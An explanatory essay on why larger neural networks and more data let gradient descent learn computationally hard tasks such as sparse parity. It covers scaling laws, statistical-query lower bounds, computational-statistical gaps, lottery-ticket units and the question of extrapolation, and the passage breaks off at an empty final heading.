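# Why larger models and more data bring computationally harder problems within reach, and whether neural networks extrapolate

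## The two questions and the terms they need

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Over the past decade, researchers have built networks with more of these numbers and trained them on more examples, while the training procedure has stayed much the same. Performance usually improves gradually as networks grow. On some tasks, though, small networks do no better than guessing, while a larger one trained the same way does clearly better than guessing.

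In the Word in Context test, a language model (a network that learns to predict the next word of a text) has to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion adjustable numbers, scored at chance after seeing one worked example. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM, which also reads text left to right, rose above chance when it grew from 62 billion to 540 billion adjustable numbers. GPT-3's developers had suspected its design or training objective, but they were probably wrong, because PaLM improved without the changes they proposed.

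This observation raises two questions. The first is why more adjustable numbers and more examples make a task learnable when the method has not changed. The second is whether the network also answers correctly on inputs unlike its training data, and whether larger networks do so more often.

Both questions are hard to study in language models, because nobody can say exactly what a task like Word in Context requires. Theorists therefore often study a small puzzle instead. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which *k* switches out of a row of *n* control a light bulb. Flipping any of the *k* toggles the bulb, and the other switches do nothing. The learner sees random settings of all *n* switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which *k* matter. The puzzle is usually called sparse parity, because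 the bulb depends on whether an even or an odd number of the relevant switches are on.

Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 small networks on such puzzles. For their main comparison, they varied the network size and the number of examples, kept the step size, number of training steps and other training settings fixed, and ran each combination 50 times. At some dataset sizes, enlarging the network raised the share of successful runs from 0% to 100%.

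### Parameters, loss and training

The adjustable numbers are the network's **parameters**, most of which are weights that multiply an input. The networks in this experiment have one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the switch positions by its own weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' results. The number of units is the network's width. With 50 switches, a network of width 10 has 521 parameters and one of width 100,000 has about 5.2 million.

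The **loss** measures how bad a model's outputs are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on the token that actually comes next is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 0.11 for a probability of nine tenths.

Training lowers the loss by **stochastic gradient descent (SGD)**, which changes the parameters a little at a time on the evidence of a few examples. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic update as

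θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope in each parameter and η for the step size. Take a network with a single parameter *w* that outputs *w* times its input, and an example with input 2 and correct output 6. At *w* = 1 the output is 2, the squared error is 16 and the slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05, *w* moves to 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. A large network repeats this step many thousands of times, for all its parameters at once.

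The **training distribution** is the probability distribution that generates the training examples. If a network learns addition from random pairs of three-digit numbers, a test on any pair of three-digit numbers is **in-distribution**, even if that pair never appeared in training. A test on a pair of eight-digit numbers is **out-of-distribution**.

In language models only, a **chain of thought** is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. The model can do this because it produces text one token at a time. Given 47 × 36, it might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282 and that the total is 1,692. Writing these steps doesn't change the model's parameters, but the network performs another round of computation for every extra token.

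### What a scaling law predicts

The gradual part of the improvement is regular enough to fit with a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because no one can predict every next word; *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) calls it the irreducible error. A/N^α is the loss added by using a finite network, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values of A, B, α and β as about 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28. With these exponents,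 doubling the parameters shrinks A/N^α by about 21%, and doubling the data shrinks B/D^β by about 18%.

The formula helps divide a computing budget between model size and data. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives penalties of roughly 0.05 for size and 0.25 for data. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Its penalties are roughly 0.08 and 0.16, a lower total, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. An influential fit from 2020 had implied that a budget ten times larger should go mostly into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*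 (2025) explains this by deriving that the best ratio of data to parameters varies with the computing budget C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it hardly changes when α and β are close.

The law doesn't predict which tasks a model will be able to do. L is an average over all the text, so a single skill may barely affect it. If one token in a million depends on a particular yes-or-no judgement, a model that goes from guessing to being certain of the right answer lowers its average loss by only about 0.0000007. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) treats loss as an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. Wei and colleagues call abilities that appear only in larger models emergent. On six tasks that showed such abilities, they found that the loss was already falling at model sizes where the scores were still near chance, but they could not use it to predict the size at which the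 scores would rise. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still lists as an open problem how to connect scaling laws with models of the mechanism in a way that would predict when more data or parameters change what a network can do.

### Three ways a task can be hard

To explain why a small network fails, we need to know what kind of obstacle it faces. The light-bulb puzzle can show three kinds. If 3 of 50 switches are relevant, there are 19,600 possible triples.

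A task is hard in the **expressive** sense if no setting of the network's weights computes the answer. Without a hidden layer, the network only adds up weighted inputs and can't solve the puzzle even when just two switches matter. Suppose on is +1, off is −1, and the bulb is lit when both switches agree. The network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, which should be positive when the bulb is lit and negative when it is dark. Its outputs for the two lit settings add up to 2b, so b must be positive. Its outputs for the two dark settings also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No amount of data or training can resolve this contradiction, but adding a hidden layer makes the rule possible to represent. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives a minimum width of *k* for the kind of unit described above, while a single unit with a sine-wave response can represent the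 rule. So whether a task is hard in this sense depends on the network's design.

**Statistical** hardness means that the examples do not determine the answer. Each random example is consistent with about half of the wrong triples and rules out the rest. After 10 examples, about 19 wrong triples still fit on average, and no amount of computation could tell them from the right one. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong triple still fits is below 2%. The number of examples needed grows only as *k* log *n*, so it takes relatively few to remove this obstacle.

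A task is hard in the **computational** sense if suitable weights exist and the data determine the answer, but finding it takes too long. The light-bulb puzzle gives almost no feedback on partial success. A guess with two of the three switches right predicts the bulb correctly half the time, no better than a guess with none right. A learner that scores one guess after another therefore can't tell whether it is getting closer, and has to try triples until it hits the right one. That is easy with 19,600 triples, but with 300 switches and 10 relevant ones there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ candidates. Eighty examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the right one, but a machine checking a billion candidates a second would take about 44 years to try them all.

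However, if every label is correct, Gaussian elimination, a method from linear algebra, solves the puzzle quickly. If even a small share of the labels is wrong, researchers believe the computation must grow roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*. Barak and colleagues cite a proof of this kind of limit for learners that use only noisy averages over the data, such as noisy gradient descent.

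### Why it is strange that scale helps

The jump from 0% to 100% in the experiment by Edelman and colleagues must have a computational cause. Their puzzles had at most 300 switches, of which three or four were relevant, and even their narrowest networks, with 10 hidden units, could represent the rule. The largest puzzle has about 331 million possible sets of relevant switches, and fewer than 40 examples would usually be enough to identify the right one. The smallest dataset had 100. So the narrow networks that failed could have represented the answer and had enough data to identify it, but training did not find it.

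In the experiment, extra width practically never lowered the success rate, although there are two reasons to expect that it would. First, a wider network has more weights to set, and random initial weights are hardly ever close to a solution. Barak and colleagues put the chance at exponentially small in *n*. Second, a wide network can fit 100 examples in countless ways that fail on the next one. The data single out one answer only for a learner that considers nothing but parities of the right size, and a network isn't restricted to those. By the standard bounds of classical learning theory, which depend on how many functions a model can represent, this danger grows with size. Simon and colleagues see the same mismatch between theory and results across the field, where neural networks train and generalize better than classical theory can guarantee or explain.

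Training tends to succeed more often when there are more examples than are needed to determine the answer. This is similarly puzzling, because the extra examples add no information about which switches matter, and each takes time to process.

I̶n neither case is the benefit unlimited.

Barak and colleagues found that training time stops improving once a network is wide enough. In the sweeps by Edelman and colleagues, some networks that succeeded on a small dataset failed on a larger one, which the experimenters did not try to explain. A wider network has more weights, but the puzzle with 50 switches still has 19,600 candidate triples. If training somehow searches among triples rather than among weight settings, extra units need not hinder the search and might even divide it between them.

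### How far a learned answer reaches

All the successes described so far are in-distribution. Edelman and colleagues tested each network on 10,000 new settings of the switches, drawn at random the same way as the training settings. Hoffmann and colleagues measured loss on text from the same source as the training text. Neither result shows how a network performs on data from a different distribution, and *From Approximation to Emergence* lists guarantees for that case among the field's open problems.

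A small change to the puzzle shows why extrapolation is a separate question. Suppose switches 1, 3 and 4 control the bulb, but switches 1 and 2 are in the same position in every training example. The triple 2, 3, 4 then fits the data as well as the true one. A million more examples of the same kind would not distinguish the two, and a network that had learned the wrong triple would pass every in-distribution test. It would fail whenever switches 1 and 2 differ, which is half of all possible settings.

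A larger network might get those settings right because something in its training favours the true rule. It might also get them right because its larger dataset included examples where the two switches differ, in which case the test is no longer out-of-distribution. These explanations are hard to tell apart in language models, because parameters and data usually grow together and the training text is too vast for anyone to inspect in full. Explaining why scale makes hard tasks learnable therefore involves the question of extrapolation, since a larger model that solves a new task may have learned a more general rule, or its training data may now cover the cases on which the smaller model failed.

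## Problems with enough data but too little computation

In the puzzle with 50 switches and three relevant ones, identifying the right triple among 19,600 takes about 14 bits of information. If six switches control the bulb, there are 15.9 million possible sets, and identifying the right one takes about 24 bits. Each label supplies at most one bit, and the learner needs only about 30 random examples to identify a set of six as reliably as 20 identify a triple. But a learner that tries the sets one by one has about 800 times as many to try.

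A **computational-statistical gap** is a range of sample sizes in which the data determine the answer but no known efficient algorithm finds it. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1989 paper that worked out how many examples a learner needs and suggested there might be a trade-off between examples and computation.

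The upper end of the gap depends on the type of learner. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), a learner that works only with averages over the data needs on the order of *n*^(*k*−1) examples. Ignoring constant factors, that is 2,500 examples for triples and about 310 million for sets of six.

### Why a nearly right guess earns no credit

If on is +1 and off is −1, the state of the bulb is the product of the relevant switches. Suppose switches 1, 2 and 3 are relevant, so the label is x₁x₂x₃, and the learner guesses 1, 2 and 5. The guess gives the correct label when x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₅ have the same sign, so their product is +1. Every switch value squared is 1, so the product reduces to x₃x₅. Switches 3 and 5 are independent, so this is +1 half the time. By the same calculation, each of the 19,599 wrong triples gives the correct label half the time.

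### Learning from averages

A learner could measure something more informative than the score of one guess. A **statistical query (SQ)** algorithm can choose any function of the switch settings and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receive an estimate of that function's average over the training distribution. The estimate can be off by up to a tolerance τ, and the algorithm has no access to individual examples.

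This freedom helps little. The relevant set affects the average only through the correlation between the chosen function and the parity of that set. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of these correlations, summed over all possible sets, can't exceed 1. At most 1/τ² sets can then have a correlation larger than τ. For every other set the reply can be the same number, so one query tests at most 1/τ² candidates. With a tolerance of 0.1, each query tests at most 100 candidates, so the search takes at least about 196 queries for triples and 159,000 for sets of six. A finer tolerance reduces the number of queries but requires more examples, since estimating an average to within 0.1 takes about 100 examples and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 10,000.

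Gradient descent also works with averages. Each component of the gradient is an average, over a batch of examples, of a function of the input and label that depends on the current weights. If the gradient is noisy enough, descent can do no better than an SQ algorithm. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how much noise this takes in terms of the gradient's rounding error ρ and the batch size *b*. When *b* is well above log(*n*)/ρ², SGD is no more powerful than SQ algorithms. When *b* is below 1/(8ρ), SGD can simulate any algorithm that reads individual examples. For *n* = 50 switches and a rounding error of 0.001, these thresholds are about 4 million and 125 examples, and they proved neither result for batch sizes in between.

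So the SQ bound doesn't strictly apply to SGD with small batches and precise arithmetic, but Barak and colleagues point out that avoiding it requires a very particular network design. For ordinary fully connected networks of limited size, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a bound of about *n*^(*k*−1) training steps as conjectured, and proven under specific assumptions such as noisy gradients of the exact average loss. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses SQ bounds to derive lower bounds on how wide a network must be to learn from noisy gradients.

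Abbe and Sandon (2018) prove in *Provable limitations of deep learning* that noisy gradient descent fails on random parities if the number of relevant bits grows with *n*, even when the noise is exponentially small. They also trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid, each labeled by whether its number of black squares was even or odd. The network learned the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

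### The exception for correct labels

Gaussian elimination would almost certainly have needed fewer than 200 of those images. It treats each example as an equation with one unknown per switch, equal to 1 if the switch is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The label gives whether an even or odd number of the relevant switches are on. With 50 switches, slightly more than 50 examples determine all the unknowns. Solving the equations takes on the order of 50³, or 125,000, operations, whether three switches are relevant or six.

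The method works by adding equations together, so one wrong label spoils every equation it enters. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that when some labels are wrong, no known algorithm runs in time *n* to a power that grows more slowly than *k*. The hardness of sparse parity thus depends on either errors in the labels or a restriction to algorithms that use averages, which are different conditions. Abbe and Sandon note that the tiny gradient noise in their proof would not stop Gaussian elimination if it were in the labels instead.

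To test whether a network could be carrying out something like Gaussian elimination during training, Barak and colleagues randomly flipped labels in a puzzle with 50 switches, three of them relevant. A network with 100 hidden units still learned the correct rule when they flipped 49% of the labels, although that many flipped labels would have made Gaussian elimination useless.

### How networks perform near the limit

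In their main experiments, Barak and colleagues used correct labels and fresh examples at every step. They trained 15 kinds of network, including networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, single units with zigzag, polynomial or sine-wave responses, and a design that multiplies *k* weighted sums together. The puzzles had 10, 20 or 30 switches, of which two, three or four were relevant. They used batch sizes from 1 to 1,024 and varied the loss function and the distribution of the starting weights.

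A run succeeded if the network classified all of 8,192 test examples correctly within 100,000 steps. For every combination of settings, at least one of four step sizes led to success in at least 5 of 25 runs. Networks with only *k* hidden units were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16. Transformers, the design behind most language models, also needed batches of at least 16 and were trained with a different optimizer, Adam.

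The number of steps grew roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*, close to the SQ limit. This is surprising, because nothing in the networks' design encodes the fact that only a few switches matter, and a search through all possible weight settings would take time exponential in *n*. But the result would also fit SGD searching at random until it finds the right set.

Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject this explanation. If training were a random search, its chance of success would be the same at every step, and about 10,000 of a million runs would finish within the first hundredth of the average time. Their histogram of a million runs shows none finishing near the start. The time to success also depended heavily on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw afterwards. In a random search, the variation would come from the later steps.

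The exponent for training time also got worse on larger puzzles, which would not happen in a random search through sets of switches. The near-optimal scaling was therefore shown only for small puzzles, and we can't assume that it continues.

### Progress before the loss falls

A single unit with five switches, of which 1 and 2 are relevant, shows what training does instead. All its weights start at 1, and it outputs the weighted sum of the switches if that is positive and zero otherwise. The loss is minus the label times the output. The initial gradient for weight *i* is therefore minus the average of the label times xᵢ over all examples, with those in which most switches are off counted as zero.

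For weight 1, multiplying the label x₁x₂ by x₁ leaves x₂. Switch 2 is usually on when most switches are on, so the average is 3/16. For weight 3, the product is x₁x₂x₃, which is only weakly related to whether most switches are on, and its average is −1/16. Gradient descent therefore raises weights 1 and 2 three times as fast as it lowers weights 3, 4 and 5. The first gradient already shows which two switches control the bulb, although no single switch is correlated with it.

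In general, the gradient for a relevant weight involves a product of *k* − 1 switches, and the gradient for an irrelevant weight involves a product of *k* + 1. Barak and colleagues call the difference in size a Fourier gap, because the averages in these gradients are Fourier coefficients (correlations with parities) of the function that gives the position of most switches. When *k* is even, the relevant gradients are larger by a factor of (*n* − *k*)/(*k* − 1). When *k* is odd, the averages are zero by symmetry unless the unit also has a constant term.

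The gap is too small to detect from a few examples. With 51 switches, two of them relevant, a relevant weight's gradient is about 0.056 in size, which is about the sampling noise in an average over 160 examples. With four relevant switches, the gradient is only about 0.0011, and it takes about 380,000 examples to reduce the noise to that level. The *n*^(*k*−1) comes from this growth in the number of examples needed.

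SGD can collect all these examples over many steps instead of in one batch. Each step moves a relevant weight by a tiny amount in a consistent direction, plus a larger random amount. After *t* steps, the consistent part has grown *t*-fold, but the random part has grown only by a factor of about the square root of *t*. The network's answers are no better than chance and the loss is flat until the relevant weights are larger than all the others, and then the error falls quickly.

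Barak and colleagues detected this progress by measuring the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which rose while the loss stayed flat. They also proved that an idealized network that multiplies *k* sums, each over its own group of switches, has an error of at least 49% for almost all of training if *k* is at least 3 and the groups are large. When they trained ordinary networks repeatedly on a limited set of examples, the networks sometimes fitted the training data first and improved on new examples only after a delay, which is known as grokking.

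In SGD, the weights accumulate evidence from every step, whereas a random search that has failed 10,000 times is no closer to the answer than when it began. Extra hidden units therefore don't divide up a search, although they do make very slow runs rarer.

The proof for ordinary networks with one hidden layer requires starting weights of exactly +1 or −1 and batches of about *n*^*k* examples, but in the experiments the networks also learned with other starting weights and from one example at a time. Barak and colleagues calculated the gap exactly for 15 switches with other random starting weights, and often found it about as large as with weights of +1 or −1. They suspect the exponent worsens on larger puzzles because the weights drift during training, which changes the gradient before SGD has processed enough examples.

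### Worst-case and average-case hardness

In sparse parity, both the inputs and the relevant set are random, so its hardness is **average-case**, meaning that typical instances are hard. A problem is hard in the **worst case** if no efficient algorithm solves every instance, though most instances may be easy. The usual evidence for worst-case hardness is a proof that the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check efficiently. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm that solves every instance.

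Training a neural network is hard in this sense. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, study whether a given network has weights that bring its loss on a given dataset below a given threshold. Earlier work often allowed weights with infinitely many digits, but Doron-Arad and Mossel limit the number of digits, as a real computer does. For deep networks whose units replace negative totals with zero (ReLU networks), the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. For deep networks whose units apply a polynomial such as squaring, it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of NP problems, which researchers believe is harder still. A single step of gradient descent remains efficient for ReLU networks.

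These results don't predict whether training will fail on a particular dataset. Abbe and colleagues note that fitting a network with only two hidden units is NP-hard, even when such a network produced the labels. But Barak and colleagues trained networks with ten hidden units on random parities without difficulty.

Learning problems involve random data, so their hardness is difficult to derive from a worst-case assumption. Blanc and colleagues give what they describe as the first computational-statistical tradeoff based on NP-hardness, and their construction also shows how extra examples can save computation. It uses satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that make a logical formula true. Each informative example contains the formula and a position number, and its label is the bit at that position in an encoded solution.

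One informative example reveals the formula, which in principle is enough to learn everything, since the learner can search for the solution. But the search may take exponential time. With a number of examples proportional to *n*, the learner can read the solution off the labels without searching. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of NP problems, a constant factor more data reduces the running time from exponential to linear, even though the learner could have worked out everything in the additional examples from the first one.

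*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) argues that an efficient program can't generate representative training data for an NP-hard problem. Suppose such a program uses random coin flips to produce instances labelled "yes" or "no". Anyone with the record of the coin flips can rerun the program and confirm the label, so the record is a short proof of the answer, even when the answer is "no". Researchers generally assume that NP-hard problems have some "no" instances without short proofs (in technical terms, that NP and coNP differ). If so, the program can never produce those instances, and the instances it does produce form a problem that is not NP-hard.

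They tested the practical risk on the database problem of deciding whether the results of one query always contain the results of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with an exact solver and rewrote each pair 99 times in ways that preserved the label. After 15 million training examples, their network reached 94.2% accuracy on new data from the same generator. Accuracy was lower on the complete set of 537 million small query pairs, where always answering "no" would score above 90%. It was lower still on a balanced set of larger pairs.

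The theorem is weaker than it may sound. Yehuda and colleagues note that it concerns the data, not what networks can learn, and that an application may need only an easier sub-problem. A sub-problem that isn't NP-hard can also be very difficult. For example, a program can choose a secret set of switches and generate thousands of noisy examples in an instant, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the set when *k* is large. The argument does mean that a high score on generated data doesn't show that a network has learned to solve the full problem.

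### What a larger budget can and cannot do

If the cost of training is proportional to the number of possible sets, a computing budget 800 times larger lets a learner with 50 switches handle six relevant ones instead of three. The same budget would also let it find three relevant switches among about 460. Solving either puzzle would look like a new ability, because a learner shows no partial progress if its budget runs out too early. But the cost still follows the same formula. With 1,000 switches, going from three relevant ones to four multiplies the number of sets by about 250, and a larger model or more data doesn't change that if the method stays the same.

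Harder problems can therefore come within reach because there is now enough computation to solve them, where before there was slightly too little, or because more data makes part of the search unnecessary. Neither change means that the network can solve an NP-hard problem in general, or that the limits on learning from averages no longer apply to SGD.

Many practical tasks may also be much easier than parity. Abbe and Sandon expect this to be true of images, because the objects in a picture are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights is likely to pick up some of that last correlation, and training can build on it. In such a task a partly right answer reduces the error, so the computation needed need not grow as it does for parity.

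## How examples, width, training time and luck replace one another

The result of training a neural network depends on the number of parameters, the number of training steps, the number of examples used to compute each gradient, and luck in the random starting weights. Edelman and colleagues argue that for sparse parity, each of these can make up for a shortage of the others.

This would explain why scale makes hard tasks learnable. Gradient training is subject to a limit of the statistical query kind that applies to a product of resources, and scaling raises that product. Once the product is large enough, a network can learn a puzzle that smaller networks failed to learn with the same method.

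### A limit on a product

The limit is a theorem about gradient descent with inexact gradients. Let *r* be the number of parameters, *T* the number of steps, τ the largest error in any component of the gradient, and δ the probability of success over the random starting weights. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* switches out of *n*. If

rT/(τ²δ) ≤ ½ C(n, k),

then for at least one set of relevant switches, the weights during the first *T* steps are independent of the rule with probability at least 1 − δ. Estimating a gradient to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the left side is roughly parameters times steps times examples, divided by δ.

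The proof counts gradient components, of which there are *r* at each step and *rT* in the whole run. As with statistical queries, each component depends on the relevant switches only through a correlation, whose square averages at most 1/C(*n*, *k*) over all possible sets. The largest of the *rT* squares is therefore at most *rT*/C(*n*, *k*) on average. If this bound is well below τ², errors of size τ can cancel the rule's effect on every component, and the weights move as they would if every label were zero.

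A learner can get past the limit by increasing any one resource. Testing every set in turn takes about *n*^*k* steps but very few examples. Testing many sets in parallel takes fewer steps but more parameters. Testing a random tenth of the sets cuts the work tenfold and succeeds one time in ten. A learner can also split the increase between resources, for example by using about *n*^(*k*/2) parameters and *n*^(*k*/2) examples.

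If every step uses all the examples, parameters times steps times examples is also roughly the number of operations in the whole run, so the theorem effectively sets a minimum amount of computation. Edelman and colleagues suggest this could be one reason why scaling laws depend jointly on model size, data and training time.

For small puzzles, the theorem gives only a weak necessary condition. With 300 switches, a network with 10 hidden units has 3,021 parameters. If four switches are relevant, τ is 0.1 and the required chance of success is one half, the theorem rules out learning only in the first 273 steps. It also assumes that the errors hinder learning as much as possible. To explain why a narrow network still fails after thousands of steps, we have to look at the individual hidden units.

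### Why some hidden units need fewer examples

When Barak and colleagues supplied fresh examples at every step, even narrow networks eventually received enough examples to identify the relevant switches. With a fixed dataset, later steps reuse the same examples, so the sampling error no longer averages out. A hidden unit whose gradient is weaker than this error may never identify the switches.

Width helps because the units start with different weights, and some need far fewer examples than others. Edelman and colleagues call the units that need fewer examples "winning lottery tickets". They analyze a simplified case in which each unit starts with a weight of 1 on *s* randomly chosen switches and 0 on the rest. Training can change all of these weights.

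Suppose there are 100 switches, four of them relevant, and *s* is 21. A unit has about a 1 in 655 chance of starting with all four relevant switches among its 21. For such a unit, the puzzle effectively has 21 switches instead of 100. Ignoring constant factors, the number of examples needed to detect the relevant ones falls from 100³ (a million) to 21³ (about 9,300). A network with 10 hidden units will probably have no such unit, but one with 3,000 has about a 99% chance of having at least one.

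Most of the other units contribute nothing at first. If a unit is missing connections to two or more of the relevant switches, its average gradient is zero. If it is missing a connection to exactly one, only the weight for that switch has a nonzero average gradient.

A smaller *s* makes lucky units rarer, but each one needs fewer examples. In the theorem, the required width grows as (*n*/*s*)^*k* and the number of examples as *n*²(*s*/*k*)^(*k*−1), apart from a logarithmic factor. If *s* is a fixed fraction of *n*, the width need not grow with *n*, but the number of examples grows as *n*^(*k*+1). If *s* stays constant, about *n*² examples are enough, but the width must grow as *n*^*k*.

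A unit can also start with fewer than *k* switches. If four of 50 switches are relevant and each unit starts with two, about 1 unit in 204 starts with two relevant switches and has to learn only the other two. For this case, Edelman and colleagues prove only that part of the network approximately computes the parity after one gradient step. They don't prove that the rest of training succeeds.

Only the starting weights are drawn at random, so this is not the random search that Barak and colleagues ruled out. After that draw, all the units learn in parallel, and those with lucky starting weights need the least data to find the relevant switches.

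### The success frontier

Edelman and colleagues found the same trade-off in roughly 200,000 training runs. They call the boundary between successful and unsuccessful combinations of width and dataset size a success frontier. It slopes because wider networks need fewer examples. Wide networks reached perfect accuracy with far fewer than *n*^*k* examples, and they also took fewer steps.

Near the frontier, longer training made up for missing data. Networks with barely enough examples needed many more steps, and some showed grokking. Larger datasets sometimes made training less successful, but this anomaly disappeared at larger widths.

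Sparse starting weights raised the success rate and reduced the number of examples and steps needed. In smaller experiments, connecting each unit to just two switches at the start worked best. Networks with the usual starting weights, which connect every unit to every switch, showed a similar frontier. The theorems don't cover those networks, so the lottery-ticket explanation is plausible but unproven for them.

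Edelman and colleagues also tested neural networks on 16 classification tasks with real tabular data. Networks often do worse on such data than random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The tasks resemble parity in that many columns are irrelevant and the answer can change abruptly with the value of a relevant one. Greater width almost always helped, and sparse starting weights sometimes did, especially when little data was available. Some networks beat tuned random forests. Edelman and colleagues call these results preliminary, and better accuracy alone doesn't show that lottery tickets caused the improvement.

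### How surplus examples save computation

The idea that extra data can save computation is older than this work. *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer, 2012) illustrates it with a construction by Pitt and Valiant. Suppose a light is on whenever at least one of three conditions holds, and each condition is a list of switches that must be in particular positions. With *d* switches, about *d*/ε examples are enough to determine the rule to within an error rate of ε. But finding three lists that fit the examples is computationally hard under a standard assumption.

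The learner can avoid this search by rewriting the rule. "(a and b) or c" is equivalent to "(a or c) and (b or c)". In the same way, any rule with three conditions is equivalent to a list of requirements that must all hold. Each requirement has the form "u or v or w", where u, v and w are switch positions, one from each condition. There are 2*d* switch positions, so at most (2*d*)³ requirements are possible, or a million for 50 switches.

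The learner starts with all of these requirements on its list. If the light is on in an example where a requirement fails, the learner deletes that requirement. It never deletes a true one, because the light can't be on when a true requirement fails. At the end, it predicts that the light is on if every remaining requirement holds. Its predictions are correct for every training example, and its only possible mistake on new examples is to predict "off" when the light is on.

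The procedure is fast, but it searches many more rules than the original problem allowed, and some of them may fit the examples by chance. About *d*³/ε examples are enough to prevent this. For 50 switches, that is 2,500 times as many as before, ignoring constant factors.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out two gaps in this example. The hardness result applies only to learners that must output three lists, so some other efficient method might learn from *d*/ε examples. The rewritten problem might also need fewer than *d*³/ε examples. They do prove a trade-off for an artificial problem, where, under a cryptographic assumption, a polynomial increase in data reduces the running time exponentially.

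*More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) proves that extra examples can replace computation in a more natural problem. Each example has *n* features, at most three of them active, much as a search query contains only a few of all possible words. The learner's error rate has to come within ε of that of the best weighted sum with a threshold, even if no such sum fits all the labels. With unlimited computation, about *n*/ε² examples are enough. Under a widely believed assumption about random logical formulas, no efficient learner can succeed with that many, whatever form its predictions take. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that uses about *n*²/ε² examples.

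An even simpler algorithm needs about *n*³/ε² examples. It keeps a table of all possible inputs and records the most common label for each, or an arbitrary default if the input never appeared in training. This learner needs no search because its data cover the inputs, so its success is not evidence of extrapolation.

### When extra width is no help

In these constructions, a larger set of possible rules makes the search easier but requires more data. The same can happen with neural networks. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, observe that fitting the training data becomes easy when a network's last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. Suppose there are 100 units and 100 examples. If we freeze the hidden units at their random starting weights, each example gives one linear equation in the 100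 output weights. These equations almost always have an exact solution, which a computer can find quickly.

Livni and colleagues expect such a network to overfit in any realistic case. They take the result as a sign that training gets computationally easier as networks grow, and their experiments support this. *On the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) describes a test in which a random network with 60 hidden units generated the labels, and the networks fitted to them were one, two, four or eight times its size.

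If the hidden units are frozen, training can't change the network's features. Very wide networks can behave almost the same way even when all their weights are trained, because each weight stays close to its starting value. Theorists call this the **kernel regime**. The lottery-ticket explanation depends on feature learning, which is training that does change the features.

In the kernel regime, sparse parity takes on the order of *n*^*k* examples, however wide the network is. With fixed features and *m* examples, the learned function is a combination of *m* functions that depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Because the parities of different sets are uncorrelated, *m* functions can't represent more than *m* of them. With 1,000 examples and 19,600 possible triples, the network can account for at most about 5% of the variation in the label, averaged over the triples. A very wide network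 of this kind still fails, even though it has more than enough parameters to escape the product limit.

A model can also need parameters to store information. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*, construct a task in which the label is the parity of a set of switches, and a string of α bits specifies which switches are in the set. If the string is random, a model needs about α parameters to predict well, because it has to store nearly the whole string.

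Suppose a pseudorandom generator has expanded a seed of λ bits into the string. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the output of such a program from random bits. A learner with unlimited computation can work out the seed and store only that. An efficient learner can't, so its model still needs about α parameters. With a seed of 1,000 bits, α could be a million. A network that relies on lottery tickets needs its extra units only to find the rule, but here the efficient learner's finished model has to be large too. Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happens in real-world problems.

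### Exceptions to the limit

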